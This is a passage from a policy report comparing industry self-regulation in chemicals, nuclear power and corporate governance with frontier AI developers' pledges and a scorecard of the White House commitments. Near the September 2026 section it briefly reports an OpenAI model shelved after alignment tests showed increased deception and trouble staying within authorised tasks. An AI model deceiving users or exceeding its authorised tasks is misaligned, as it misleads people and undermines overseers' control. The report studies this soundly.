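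The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%. A second method, which paired members' plants with similar ones, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, but even that implied savings of $180 million a year. One possible reason for the contrast with pollution is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own staff, whereas steady emissions mostly harm the neighbours. A shared code may work mainly where it helps companies do something that is already profitable for them.

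### What outside certification changed

The obvious remedy was outside verification. When Lenox presented the findings again in 2002, an industry representative replied that the association had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with third-party verification (Duke Chronicle, 2002). That year the association announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member's management system. The requirement took effect in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits.

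The usual way to test such a change is to measure how much faster members' emissions fell after 2005 than before, then subtract the change at non-members' plants over the same years. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) did this in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* and found no significant effect. In the final version of the study, which covered 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) again found no discernible effect on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) studied accidents at 1,136 facilities in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* and found no significant change in their frequency or severity.

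The most likely explanation is that the auditors certified that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing progress, but did not require it to reach any particular level of emissions. The programme may also have had less left to add as regulation grew. According to Vidovic and colleagues, laws and regulations covered 13% of its original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002.

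Certification sometimes works. Vidovic and colleagues point to two careful studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, in which certified facilities cut their pollution more than uncertified ones. Responsible Care modelled its certification on ISO 14001, so the difference in results is hard to explain simply. Still, the chemical industry's results are a warning about the outside audits in the 2026 White House accord. If the auditors confirm only that a developer has internal controls, the developer can pass without testing its models any better.

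### The Business Roundtable statement

The open letters signed by AI executives are closer to the Statement on the Purpose of a Corporation than to Responsible Care, which had codes. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large US companies, published the statement in August 2019. In it, 181 chief executives promised to "deliver value" to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. The association's previous statement, from 1997, had put shareholders first. Fortune (2021) reported that Luca Enriques, a professor of corporate law at Oxford, thought the new promise "too generic to actually benefit stakeholders".

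In *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) tested whether the signatories' promise was sincere. If it was, they expected companies to write it into the guidelines that direct their boards. They collected more than 600 documents from the 128 US public companies that had signed, covering the two years after the statement. In that time 105 of the companies revised their guidelines, but only nine changed the wording on corporate purpose, and 57 kept wording that put shareholders first. Apple revised its guidelines on the first anniversary of the statement and kept a sentence about serving the long-term interests of shareholders that mentioned no one else.

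Shareholders also submitted more than 40 proposals asking companies how they would implement the statement. The 26 companies that received them opposed every one, and most replied that signing had not required them to change how they treated stakeholders. Bebchuk and Tallarita had earlier found that chief executives generally signed without asking their boards, although boards normally approve major decisions.

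Martin Lipton and William Savitt, corporate lawyers who support the statement, called the method "a farce". They argued in *More Myths from Lucian Bebchuk* (2021) that companies' existing rules already let them help employees and communities, so there was no reason to expect new wording in the companies' guidelines. They pointed instead to what companies had done. JPMorgan Chase had committed billions of dollars to minority communities, General Motors had elected a board with a majority of women, and scores of large companies had agreed to measure themselves against standard social and environmental metrics.

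Lipton and Savitt are right that guidelines are an indirect measure of conduct, and Bebchuk and Tallarita had no comparison group of companies that had not signed. But the examples do not show that the statement caused anything, since a bank may invest in minority communities for many reasons. The objection is also weaker against the replies to shareholders, in which the companies themselves denied that signing required a change. However, a company that wants to defeat a proposal has some reason to play down its obligations, and "no change needed" may mean it thought it was already keeping the promise. On balance, the evidence suggests that the statement changed little, though it cannot rule out changes that were not recorded in the documents.

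Lipton and Savitt's objection is weaker when an AI developer has promised to publish a document. A developer that promised to publish a safety framework and did not do so has broken its promise, even if it did good work in private.

### The nuclear operators' institute

The usual example of success is American nuclear power. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the country's reactor operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which started with an annual budget of $11 million, according to Reason's *Insuring Nuclear Safety*. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which draws on well over one hundred interviews, describes safety practice before the accident as appalling and reports a transformation in safety standards, operations and management in the years that followed. Rees concluded that INPO had been a powerful force for change.

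The institute had advantages that Responsible Care lacked. It sent teams of experienced operators who knew where problems were likely to be to inspect every US nuclear plant. Insurance also gave the companies a strong reason to listen. Under the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law on nuclear liability, the operators in effect insured one another, so each could have to pay for an accident at another company's reactor. Devanney, a pro-nuclear blogger, writes that a plant outside the institute would have found it nearly impossible to get insurance.

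Operators also answered to a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that the institute twice gave the commission its assessment of an operator, and that in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. They add that the industry had few companies and that regulation limited competition between them, so an operator lost little business to rivals by being careful.

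The watchdog group POGO, however, accused the commission of giving in to the industry, and quoted a commissioner who complained in 1985 that the agency was eager to obstruct its own work. If POGO was right, either the threat of regulation mattered less than Rees believed or the industry was less safe than it seemed.

The institute is the case that went well, but it is also the one researchers are least able to test. Unlike in chemicals, every operator joined, so there were no non-members to show what would have happened otherwise, and the accident had given all of them a reason to improve. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries generally, a programme's effect is hard to identify when nearly all the companies adopt it at the same time.

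### When regulators are watching

A study of air pollution rules provides firmer evidence that regulators affect whether companies keep their promises. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) used data on US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to examine when facilities that promise to police themselves go on to comply better with the law. Surveillance by regulators did more than threats to make facilities follow through. According to Ruvinsky's summary of the study, Short thinks activists can also help monitor facilities.

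Short and Toffel also found that facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to keep their promises. This is discouraging because better conduct would help most at these facilities, and King and Lenox had found that the dirtier chemical companies were more likely to be in the programme. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful where organisations already want to behave well, but cannot replace enforcement.

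Andrew King, writing for the Tuck School of Business in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, similarly said that successful programmes have three things in common: pressure from campaigners or a credible threat of regulation, impartial checks on compliance, and a forum where members can revise the rules.

### How far the comparison extends to AI

| | Responsible Care | Nuclear operators' institute | Frontier AI |
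|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 130 to 160 of about 1,500 firms | All US operators | All five main developers signed the 2026 accord |
| **Who checks** | The company until 2005, then auditors of its management system | Experienced operators from the industry | Mostly the company, with some third-party evaluators |
| **Pressure on a poor performer** | Expulsion, never used | Loss of insurance, report to the regulator | No announced penalty under the 2026 accord |
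| **Competition** | Ordinary market | Limited by regulation | Intense |
| **Measure of harm** | Yearly emissions reports required by law | Accidents, which are rare | No common measure |

Frontier AI most resembles nuclear power in how few companies it has, so each developer can see who is lagging. A large developer may also value the industry's reputation enough to do more than its share, and a serious accident at one company could lead to regulation of them all. As with nuclear power, researchers have no comparison group, because every leading developer is in the 2026 accord.

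The differences between nuclear operators and AI developers matter more than the similarities. A nuclear operator could let another operator's engineers inspect its plant without losing customers to them, but an AI developer that did the same would be showing unreleased products to its closest rivals. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning would have to avoid this problem, perhaps by using inspectors who work for none of them. AI developers also have no known equivalent of the arrangement that made nuclear operators pay for one another's accidents. Without it, a developer has less reason to report a careless competitor or to pay for inspecting one.

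Product cycles in AI are also much shorter. The chemical association took 16 years to move from self-assessment to compulsory certification, and then required members to renew their certificates every three years. An audit every three years could miss whole generations of AI models, since Google's Gemini 4 Argon came less than two years after Gemini 3 Pro.

Measurement may be the hardest problem. King and Lenox could show that Responsible Care had fallen short only because the law made every large plant count its emissions in pounds, and they warned that in many industries "an investigation such as ours would be almost impossible". AI developers publish test results, but each chooses many of its own tests, and the worst harms they promise to prevent are rare or have not happened yet. If a developer skips testing whether its model would help someone with biological weapons, outsiders could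 not measure any difference unless somebody later misused the model.

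## Open letters and shared principles: what happened afterwards

There are too few frontier AI developers for the statistical comparisons that economists made between chemical plants. The alternative, which political scientists call process tracing, is to use dated documents to work out what the signatories of each statement did before and after it.

A researcher starts with the statement's exact text and date, then lists the signatories' related decisions, including earlier ones that the statement can't have caused. The next step is to look for evidence linking the statement to later decisions, such as a budget, a memo or a policy that borrows the statement's wording.

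The weakness of the method is that a statement can come before a change without causing it. How much a piece of evidence $E$ is worth depends on how much likelier it would be if the statement had mattered:

$$\frac{P(\text{mattered} \mid E)}{P(\text{did not} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{mattered})}{P(\text{did not})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{mattered})}{P(E \mid \text{did not})}$$

Most of the public evidence about AI open letters consists of actions that developers might have taken anyway, and very little of it shows why they acted. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that an open letter changed what the invented company Halden AI did. Four months after signing, Halden publishes a safety policy. If the chance of that was 60% with an effective letter and 40% without one, the observer's estimate should rise only to 27%. If instead a board paper leaked that gave the letter as the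 reason for the policy, the estimate should rise from 20% to 83%, assuming such a leak had a 20% chance of happening if the letter mattered and a 1% chance if it didn't.

### The 2015 letter and the grants

The open letter on robust and beneficial AI asked for more safety research. It followed a conference that the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, held in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Within days Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, gave the institute $10 million for research. That July the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, chosen from nearly 300 applications. Most of the money came from Musk and the rest from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker.

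However, Musk was already worried about AI. In August 2014 he had written on Twitter that it was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. That worry probably led him both to sign the letter and to give the money, and he might well have given the money without a letter. The letter may still have helped to attract applicants, because it showed academics that respected colleagues took the subject seriously.

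Most of the grants went to universities and nonprofits, so they are little evidence of how companies behaved. But Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley, held a grant from the programme and co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with five others, including employees of Google and OpenAI. The paper, written the year after the letter, credits the grant in its acknowledgements, so money raised around the letter helped to pay for it. This small, indirect link between the letter and the developers is the best documented.

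DeepMind built up a safety research group over the next two years and hired Victoria Krakovna, one of the institute's founders. But DeepMind's leaders were already concerned about AI risk before the letter. Co-founder Shane Legg had described AI as the biggest risk of the century in a 2011 interview, and the founders reportedly asked Google for an ethics board when they sold it the company in 2014.

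The largest change of 2015 was the founding of OpenAI in December, with Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs. Emails from Musk's later lawsuit against the company show that Altman proposed the idea in May because he thought someone other than Google should build the technology first. Concern about safety was part of the motive, but OpenAI also added another competitor. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, an extra team usually makes the race more dangerous.

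### Asilomar's clause against racing

At the institute's next conference, held at Asilomar in California in January 2017, the organisers kept a principle only if at least 90% of the participants supported it. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and Yann LeCun of Facebook all signed the resulting principles. A threshold that high favours wording that hardly anyone could object to. In 2017 there were no agreed safety standards for the clause against corner-cutting to refer to, and the clause does not specify who should cooperate with whom.

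OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, comes closest to following through on the Asilomar principles. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building human-level AI first. This promise was far more specific than the Asilomar clause. The charter doesn't cite the principles, but Sutskever signed them, so some influence is plausible. The charter also lets OpenAI decide whether a rival is safety-conscious enough, and OpenAI was still competing with all its rivals in November 2026.

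Competition became much fiercer after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Grant (2023) reported in The New York Times that Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI products. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (Bloomberg, 2023) reported that a manager had overruled staff who judged Google's chatbot Bard unready for release. The manager replied that senior leaders had made the decision after seeing the reviewers' concerns and had approved only a limited experimental launch.

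This looks like the corner-cutting that the Asilomar signatories wanted to prevent, but it is hard to call a broken promise. Google had not signed the principles as a company. Hassabis had signed them, but DeepMind was then a separate laboratory and had not built Bard. Because people signed as individuals and the text does not define a safety standard, almost any launch is compatible with it.

OpenAI moved further from the clause in April 2025, when it revised its safety framework to allow it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would announce any such change and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. A company would behave this way in an assurance game, where being careful is worthwhile only if the others are careful too. The provision also means that one careless developer could lead another to lower its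 standards, which the Asilomar signatories had hoped cooperation would prevent.

### The weapons pledge and Google's reversal

DeepMind's founders signed the pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, in July 2018. The order of events around it matters a great deal:

- **January 2014.** Google buys DeepMind. According to Perrigo (2024), writing in Time, DeepMind's leaders obtained a promise that nobody would use their technology for military or surveillance purposes.
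- **April to June 2018.** Thousands of Google employees protest against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google tells staff on 1 June that it won't renew the contract, and on 7 June it publishes AI principles that rule out weapons.
- **July 2018.** DeepMind and its three founders sign the pledge.
- **May 2024.** Nearly 200 DeepMind employees ask the company to end its military contracts, as Perrigo reported.
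- **February 2025.** Google removes the list of uses it had ruled out, including weapons, from its principles.

Google's ban on weapons came six weeks before the pledge, so the pledge can't have caused it. The protest is a much better explanation, since Google gave up the Maven contract and published its principles within days of each other during the dispute. For DeepMind, the pledge publicly repeated a commitment its founders had reportedly secured in private four years earlier. The employees who objected in 2024 cited Google's own principles, and in 2025 Google removed the passage that had helped them most.

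Hassabis and another Google executive, James Manyika, together announced the 2025 change, which ended a wider promise about weapons than the one Hassabis had signed. They argued that democracies should lead in AI at a time of global competition, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on goals that include national security.

The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because a company can build many kinds of military technology without building a weapon that picks its own targets. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The contracts don't show that any of them broke the 2018 pledge, which OpenAI had not signed as a company and which predated Anthropic. But much military work is secret, so outsiders might not learn of a breach for years. The pledge was specific enough that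 a company could clearly violate it, but it gave the public no way to confirm that DeepMind had kept it.

### One sentence about extinction

Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed the Statement on AI Risk on 30 May 2023. Their companies did a good deal over the following year that matched its concern:

| Date | Company | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI | Formed a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power secured by then, over four years |
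| September 2023 | Anthropic | Published its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early frontier safety framework |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Published its Frontier Safety Framework |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Disbanded the Superalignment team |

The Superalignment team is the development most plausibly connected to the statement. OpenAI announced it five weeks later and gave the same reason, that very capable AI might lead to human extinction. But OpenAI had published proposals for governing superintelligence a week before the statement, and companies seldom plan a four-year programme in five weeks. In a 2015 blog post, Altman had also called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. The statement and the team most likely came from the same long-held belief.

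The team lasted less than a year. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received the computing power OpenAI had promised. OpenAI moved some of the work to other teams, so its safety research continued after the team was disbanded. The promise of computing power was the most expensive one on the list, and nobody outside the company could have checked whether OpenAI kept it.

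Other influences on the three frameworks are better documented than the statement's. Anthropic credited ARC Evals, an outside testing group, with helping to develop its policy. OpenAI's framework appeared the month after the Bletchley summit, and Google DeepMind's four days before the Seoul summit. Governments were asking for documents of this kind, while the statement contained no specific request.

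The statement may have had more effect on politicians than on its signatories. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced the Bletchley summit the week after it appeared. But he had already met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in person on 24 May, and that meeting may also have influenced his decision.

All three companies kept building more powerful models throughout the year. Critics see this as proof of insincerity, but a person can believe both that AI might cause extinction and that a careful company should be among those building it. Amodei has argued roughly that for years. The statement is compatible with stopping, with speeding up to stay ahead of less careful rivals, and with almost anything in between, so it could hardly have constrained its signatories.

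### The calls to slow down in September 2026

Some of the same people went further in September 2026. After an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the threat to humanity, Amodei, Altman and Musk all said within days that AI development should slow down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes a plan from an essay by Amodei, under which the leading developers would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from the US and other democratic governments.

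Amodei also ranked possible agreements with authoritarian governments by feasibility. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. A "speed limit" on AI systems that develop improved versions of themselves would be the hardest. Amodei compared this limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other, and argued that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast would sacrifice little strategic advantage.

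Most of this was conditional on what other developers did. In an assurance game, where each player prefers to slow down only if the others do, a developer can consistently call for everyone to slow down and then carry on because the others have. Amodei made one unconditional promise, to admit outside evaluators to Anthropic, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. None of the executives named a date, a rate of progress or a model they would hold back.

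OpenAI then dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters (2026) reported on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

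OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra just over two weeks after the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace on 12 September. The endorsement may have influenced the decision, since cancelling a flagship model is expensive, but OpenAI might have shelved the model anyway. It already had safety standards for its releases, and a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product.

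The November releases are just as ambiguous. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the middle of the month. If GPT-6.2 replaced the cancelled model, customers waited about two to six weeks longer for a new flagship. That is a delay, but hardly the kind of slowdown Amodei described. But developers plan and train large models for months, so most of the work on both was probably under way before September, and their release dates are little evidence of any decision the companies made afterwards.

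Release dates are also a poor measure of speed. A developer can delay a launch while its own researchers use the model to build the next one, or release a finished model on schedule after postponing the training of its successor. To tell whether any developer slowed down, an outsider would need the companies' schedules from before September, the start dates of later training runs, and a consistent measure of how fast their best internal models were improving. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases, but only the company can compare those releases with its original plans.

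OpenAI's decision to postpone selling shares to the public may be stronger evidence. According to ABC News, the company said it would not do so in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts. If safety was the real reason, OpenAI accepted a financial cost for it by delaying a potentially record-breaking sale. But a company might also wait because the market looks weak or its accounts aren't ready, so this evidence is also only suggestive.

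### The Paris Declaration

Anthropic signed the Paris Declaration, which French President Emmanuel Macron had arranged, on the day it released Claude Fable 5.2. Unlike the September calls, the declaration contains commitments specific to developers.

The lists of signatories differ, partly because the text stayed open to new endorsements. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists six governments and ten companies. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, without the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The wording also differs slightly. Only the Dutch version includes verification among the matters that need immediate results. This report uses the Dutch version,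 the later of the two.

| Subject | What developers agreed to | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Build mechanisms to stop models within their control, including during training and internal use | Little, unless a developer demonstrates the mechanism |
| Disclosure | Disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks | Model cards |
| Outside evaluation | Support it where "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Whether evaluators publish their findings |
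| Test results | Publish findings that are not sensitive in a standard format and create a shared public repository | Whether the format and the repository exist |
| Incidents | Share information, and explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help | Little, because companies may share warnings privately |

The shutdown promise attracted the most attention. A company that runs a model on its own servers can already switch it off for customers, so the promise matters mainly because it also covers training and internal use, where a model might do damage before anyone outside knows it exists. The promise is limited to models "within their control". Mistral and some other signatories publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and no developer can shut down a copy on someone else's computer. The signatories addressed that problem only by acknowledging the risk that users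 will remove a model's safeguards.

Other qualifications let developers comply without changing anything. They agreed to support outside evaluation in ways "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". They also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which requires little in a country that has no such standards. The declaration sets no deadlines, whereas the White House has since added some to its September accord.

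*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, criticised the declaration as too weak. The signatories did not agree on a level of risk at which all of them would have to stop. An earlier CeSIA essay, *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, had called for an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets nuclear safety standards and sends inspectors. Such a body could set common red lines and verify that developers respected them. CeSIA expected voluntary principles to end up abandoned, circumvented or ignored.

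The record since 2015 mostly supports CeSIA on this point. But the kind of agency it proposes instead would need the participation of the governments that host the leading developers. Stanciuc notes that the US treasury secretary joined the Paris discussions but that neither the US nor China signed. Google and Meta did not sign either. A text with binding limits would probably have attracted even fewer signatures.

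### The Dumfries House Principles and the case for breadth

Google did take part in the next statement, which was much vaguer. King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private policy discussions, then ran confidential talks on a text and published ten principles on 4 December. The principles include the ideas that "prudence at the frontier is common sense", that power should not be unaccountable, and that AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design", as quoted in Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026).

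It isn't clear that anyone signed the Dumfries House Principles on AI. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. But the Ditchley Foundation, which published the principles, describes people from these companies only as participants who contributed (*Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI*, 2026). Paktechstan's *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* reports that the five-page text has no list of signatories. If so, a company could later say that one of its employees had joined a discussion and that the company had promised nothing.

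| Company | Paris Declaration | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI | Signed | Took part |
| Google, with Google DeepMind | Did not sign | Took part |
| Amazon, Nvidia | Not on the list | Took part |
| Meta | Did not sign | Not named |
| xAI | Not on the list | Not named |
| Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Mistral AI, Synthesia | Signed | Not named |

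(The foundation also mentions "other major technology companies", so some of those marked "not named" may have taken part.)

Google, Nvidia and Amazon joined the statement that contained no specific duties but not the one that did. That fits the prediction that companies prefer promises that require little of them. This evidence is weak because a company might also avoid a declaration that its own government has not signed, and because Google and Nvidia had accepted more definite duties in the White House accord that September.

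Supporters of broad principles see the lack of rules as a strength. Hassabis, now Google DeepMind's chairman, said he valued the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to questions about values and how countries work together, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). The Ditchley Foundation wants the principles to help people ask the right questions when AI presents new dilemmas. This argument is reasonable because detailed rules about AI can go out of date quickly. For example, the White House commitments of July 2023 covered only models more powerful than that year's frontier, while a principle about human accountability applies to any model.

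A broad text can also bring in people who would never agree on a detailed one. Kirka (2026) reports in *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* that Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI thought Buckingham Palace's cachet and Britain's position outside the US-China contest helped attract participants. If such meetings make rivals trust each other more, they could help in an assurance game even when the resulting text has no substance. Balliet's laboratory finding on face-to-face discussion is consistent with this.

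The other argument for breadth is that critics can quote the principles later. Thesis9 gives the example of a company that leaves people no way to appeal to a human. The text beneath the ten headings is more useful to such critics than the headings, because it calls for a human appeal when AI is involved in the most consequential decisions in areas such as health and justice. According to Paktechstan, it also reserves the decision to kill for a human. Google DeepMind helped to draft that text 22 months after Google dropped its ban on weapons. If Google ever supplies a weapon that chooses its targets alone, critics could cite both the Dumfries text and the pledge that DeepMind's founders signed in 2018.

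## Scorecards: how much of each promise can be seen from outside

The open letters promised so little that almost any conduct was compatible with them. The promises that companies made to the White House from July 2023 were more specific, and 16 companies made the same eight. Researchers can therefore build a scorecard by breaking the pledge into small questions, looking for answers in every signatory's public documents, and counting the answers they find.

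### The eight promises

Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. The White House set out the promises in a three-page document that does not specify how much testing or reporting is enough. Wang and colleagues therefore divided the text into 30 yes-or-no questions, which they call indicators. The last column below gives the 16 companies' average score on each promise.

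| Promise | What companies agreed to do | Indicators | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Attack their own models to find dangers, with help from outside experts | 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | Tell other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards | 4 | 53% |
| Weight security | Protect unreleased model weights from theft, including by staff | 3 | 17% |
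| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
| Provenance | Help people recognise AI-made audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish capabilities, limitations, suitable uses and safety tests | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | Work on safety, privacy and child protection | 4 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support AI for problems such as cancer and climate change, and educate the public | 3 | 35% |

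### How a promise becomes a percentage

A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, contained enough evidence that it had done what that part of the pledge required, and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues did not count leaks, press reports or outside analyses, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish. When an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

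Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363, or 75.6%. The whole team then discussed the disagreements. That level of agreement is respectable but not high, since two people scoring by coin toss would agree on about half. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the promises. For example, it is hard to say what a company must do to "protect children". Meta got that point for working with two child protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

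The full version of the study, which Wang and colleagues published with all their scores and reasons, shows how this worked for Anthropic on weight security:

| What the pledge required | What Anthropic had published | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the weights in a secure environment | It was introducing two-party controls and other measures to protect them | 1 |
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | Its Responsible Scaling Policy mentioned one | 1 |
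| Limit access to staff whose jobs require it | The policy discussed tools for managing access, but did not specifically mention access to weights | 0 |

Anthropic therefore scored two out of three, or 67%, on this promise. With the other seven promises included, its total was 24 out of 30, or 80%. A company that has two-party controls on its weights very probably also restricts who can access them, so the missing point may reflect how Anthropic worded its policy more than what it did.

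The overall score weights every indicator equally, so public reporting counts more than three times as much as third-party reporting. Weighting the eight promises equally instead would lower the average company's score from 53% to 49%.

### The results

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple scored lowest, with 13.3%. This report uses the average of 53.3% from the results section of Wang and colleagues' published paper. The paper's abstract gives 54%, and the abstract on the publisher's page gives 52%.

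Weight security had the lowest average score, 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it. The body of the paper gives the average as 22.9%. The difference comes from Palantir, which gets all three points in the full version's tables but is listed in the text among the 11 companies with none. Neither Palantir score means much, because the company mostly builds software around other companies' models and has few weights of its own to protect.

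Wang and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend that future commitments fit each company's business. Their scoring also awarded points for questions that did not apply. Eight of the 16 companies, including Anthropic, make no models that generate audio or images, and all eight got all four provenance points by default. Leaving those questions out for these companies would have lowered the share of points awarded from 53% to 50%.

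### What a zero can mean

The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute at New York University, asked signatories what they had done and published their replies. These make it possible to compare some of the scores with the companies' own accounts. Inflection's reply, sent two weeks after the study's cut-off date, is the most useful:

| Subject | Score from Wang and colleagues | What Inflection told the Brennan Center |
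|---|---|---|
| Weight security | 0 of 3 | It encrypted its weights, and only authorised staff with extra background checks could handle them |
| Internal red-teaming | 0 of 1 | Its own teams looked for vulnerabilities before release |
| External red-teaming | 0 of 1 | It was "exploring ways" to involve independent experts |
| Provenance | 4 of 4 | It had no formal watermarking system yet |

If Inflection's account is true, it scored zero on weight security and internal red-teaming mostly because it had not publicly disclosed its work in those areas. Its zero on external red-teaming was probably accurate. It received full marks on provenance without having a working system, presumably by default.

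Those replies would have justified about three more points, one each for internal red-teaming, securing the weights and limiting access to them. That would have raised Inflection's score from 11 to 14 out of 30. Leaving out the provenance questions as well would make it 10 out of 26, or 38%, almost the same as the original 37%. The errors nearly cancel here, but there is no reason to expect that for every company.

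Stability AI also scored zero on internal red-teaming, although it told the Brennan Center it had set up an internal programme in June 2024, six months before the cut-off. Nobody has audited either company's account, and both had reason to describe their work favourably.

Wang and colleagues accept that a company may score zero because it hasn't disclosed what it does. They defend their method by pointing out that the companies publicized these commitments heavily and say they support transparency. Earning public trust was also one of the three aims of the White House commitments. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that publishing every detail of how companies secure their model weights could help thieves. But for each of the three indicators, at least one company had published enough to satisfy it, so the others could probably say more without much risk.

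This is a good defence of the scorecard as a measure of accountability, because a company that asks for public credit for a promise should be prepared to explain how it kept the promise. But the scores still don't measure conduct, since a company could gain points by publishing a description of something it had done for years.

Public reporting is the exception, because a company with a model covered by the pledge can keep this promise only by publishing. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only five reported their safety evaluations, and only five reported adversarial testing results. This fits the prediction that signatories mostly keep the promises that require little of them, though a company may also withhold test results because they would help people misuse the model.

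An outside auditor could examine evidence about private conduct, such as the security of model weights, without publishing it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

### Did signing raise the scores?

Nobody scored the companies before July 2023, so we can't tell how much OpenAI improved after signing to reach its score of 83%. The gain could be 13 percentage points or 53, depending on whether it would have scored 70% or 30% that June.

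Some of the evidence may be older than the promises, because the automated part of the study's search covered everything since the beginning of 2023, six months before the first companies signed. When the Brennan Center asked companies what they had done to meet their commitments, two mentioned work that signing can't have caused, because it came first. OpenAI, which signed in July 2023, included a grant programme it had announced that May. Palantir, which signed in September 2023, mentioned a scheme for rewarding people who report software bugs, which it had started in 2019.

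Other replies describe work that began after the companies made the commitments. OpenAI said it then started a working group in the Frontier Model Forum on how laboratories could confidentially warn one another about dangerous capabilities. This matches the promise on information sharing closely enough to suggest a connection. Stability AI hired its first chief information security officer six months after signing. That also fits the pledge, but a growing technology company would probably have hired one anyway.

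Companies that signed earlier scored higher. The seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, while the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%. The extra two months are unlikely to explain much of the gap, since even the later group had more than 15 months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better.

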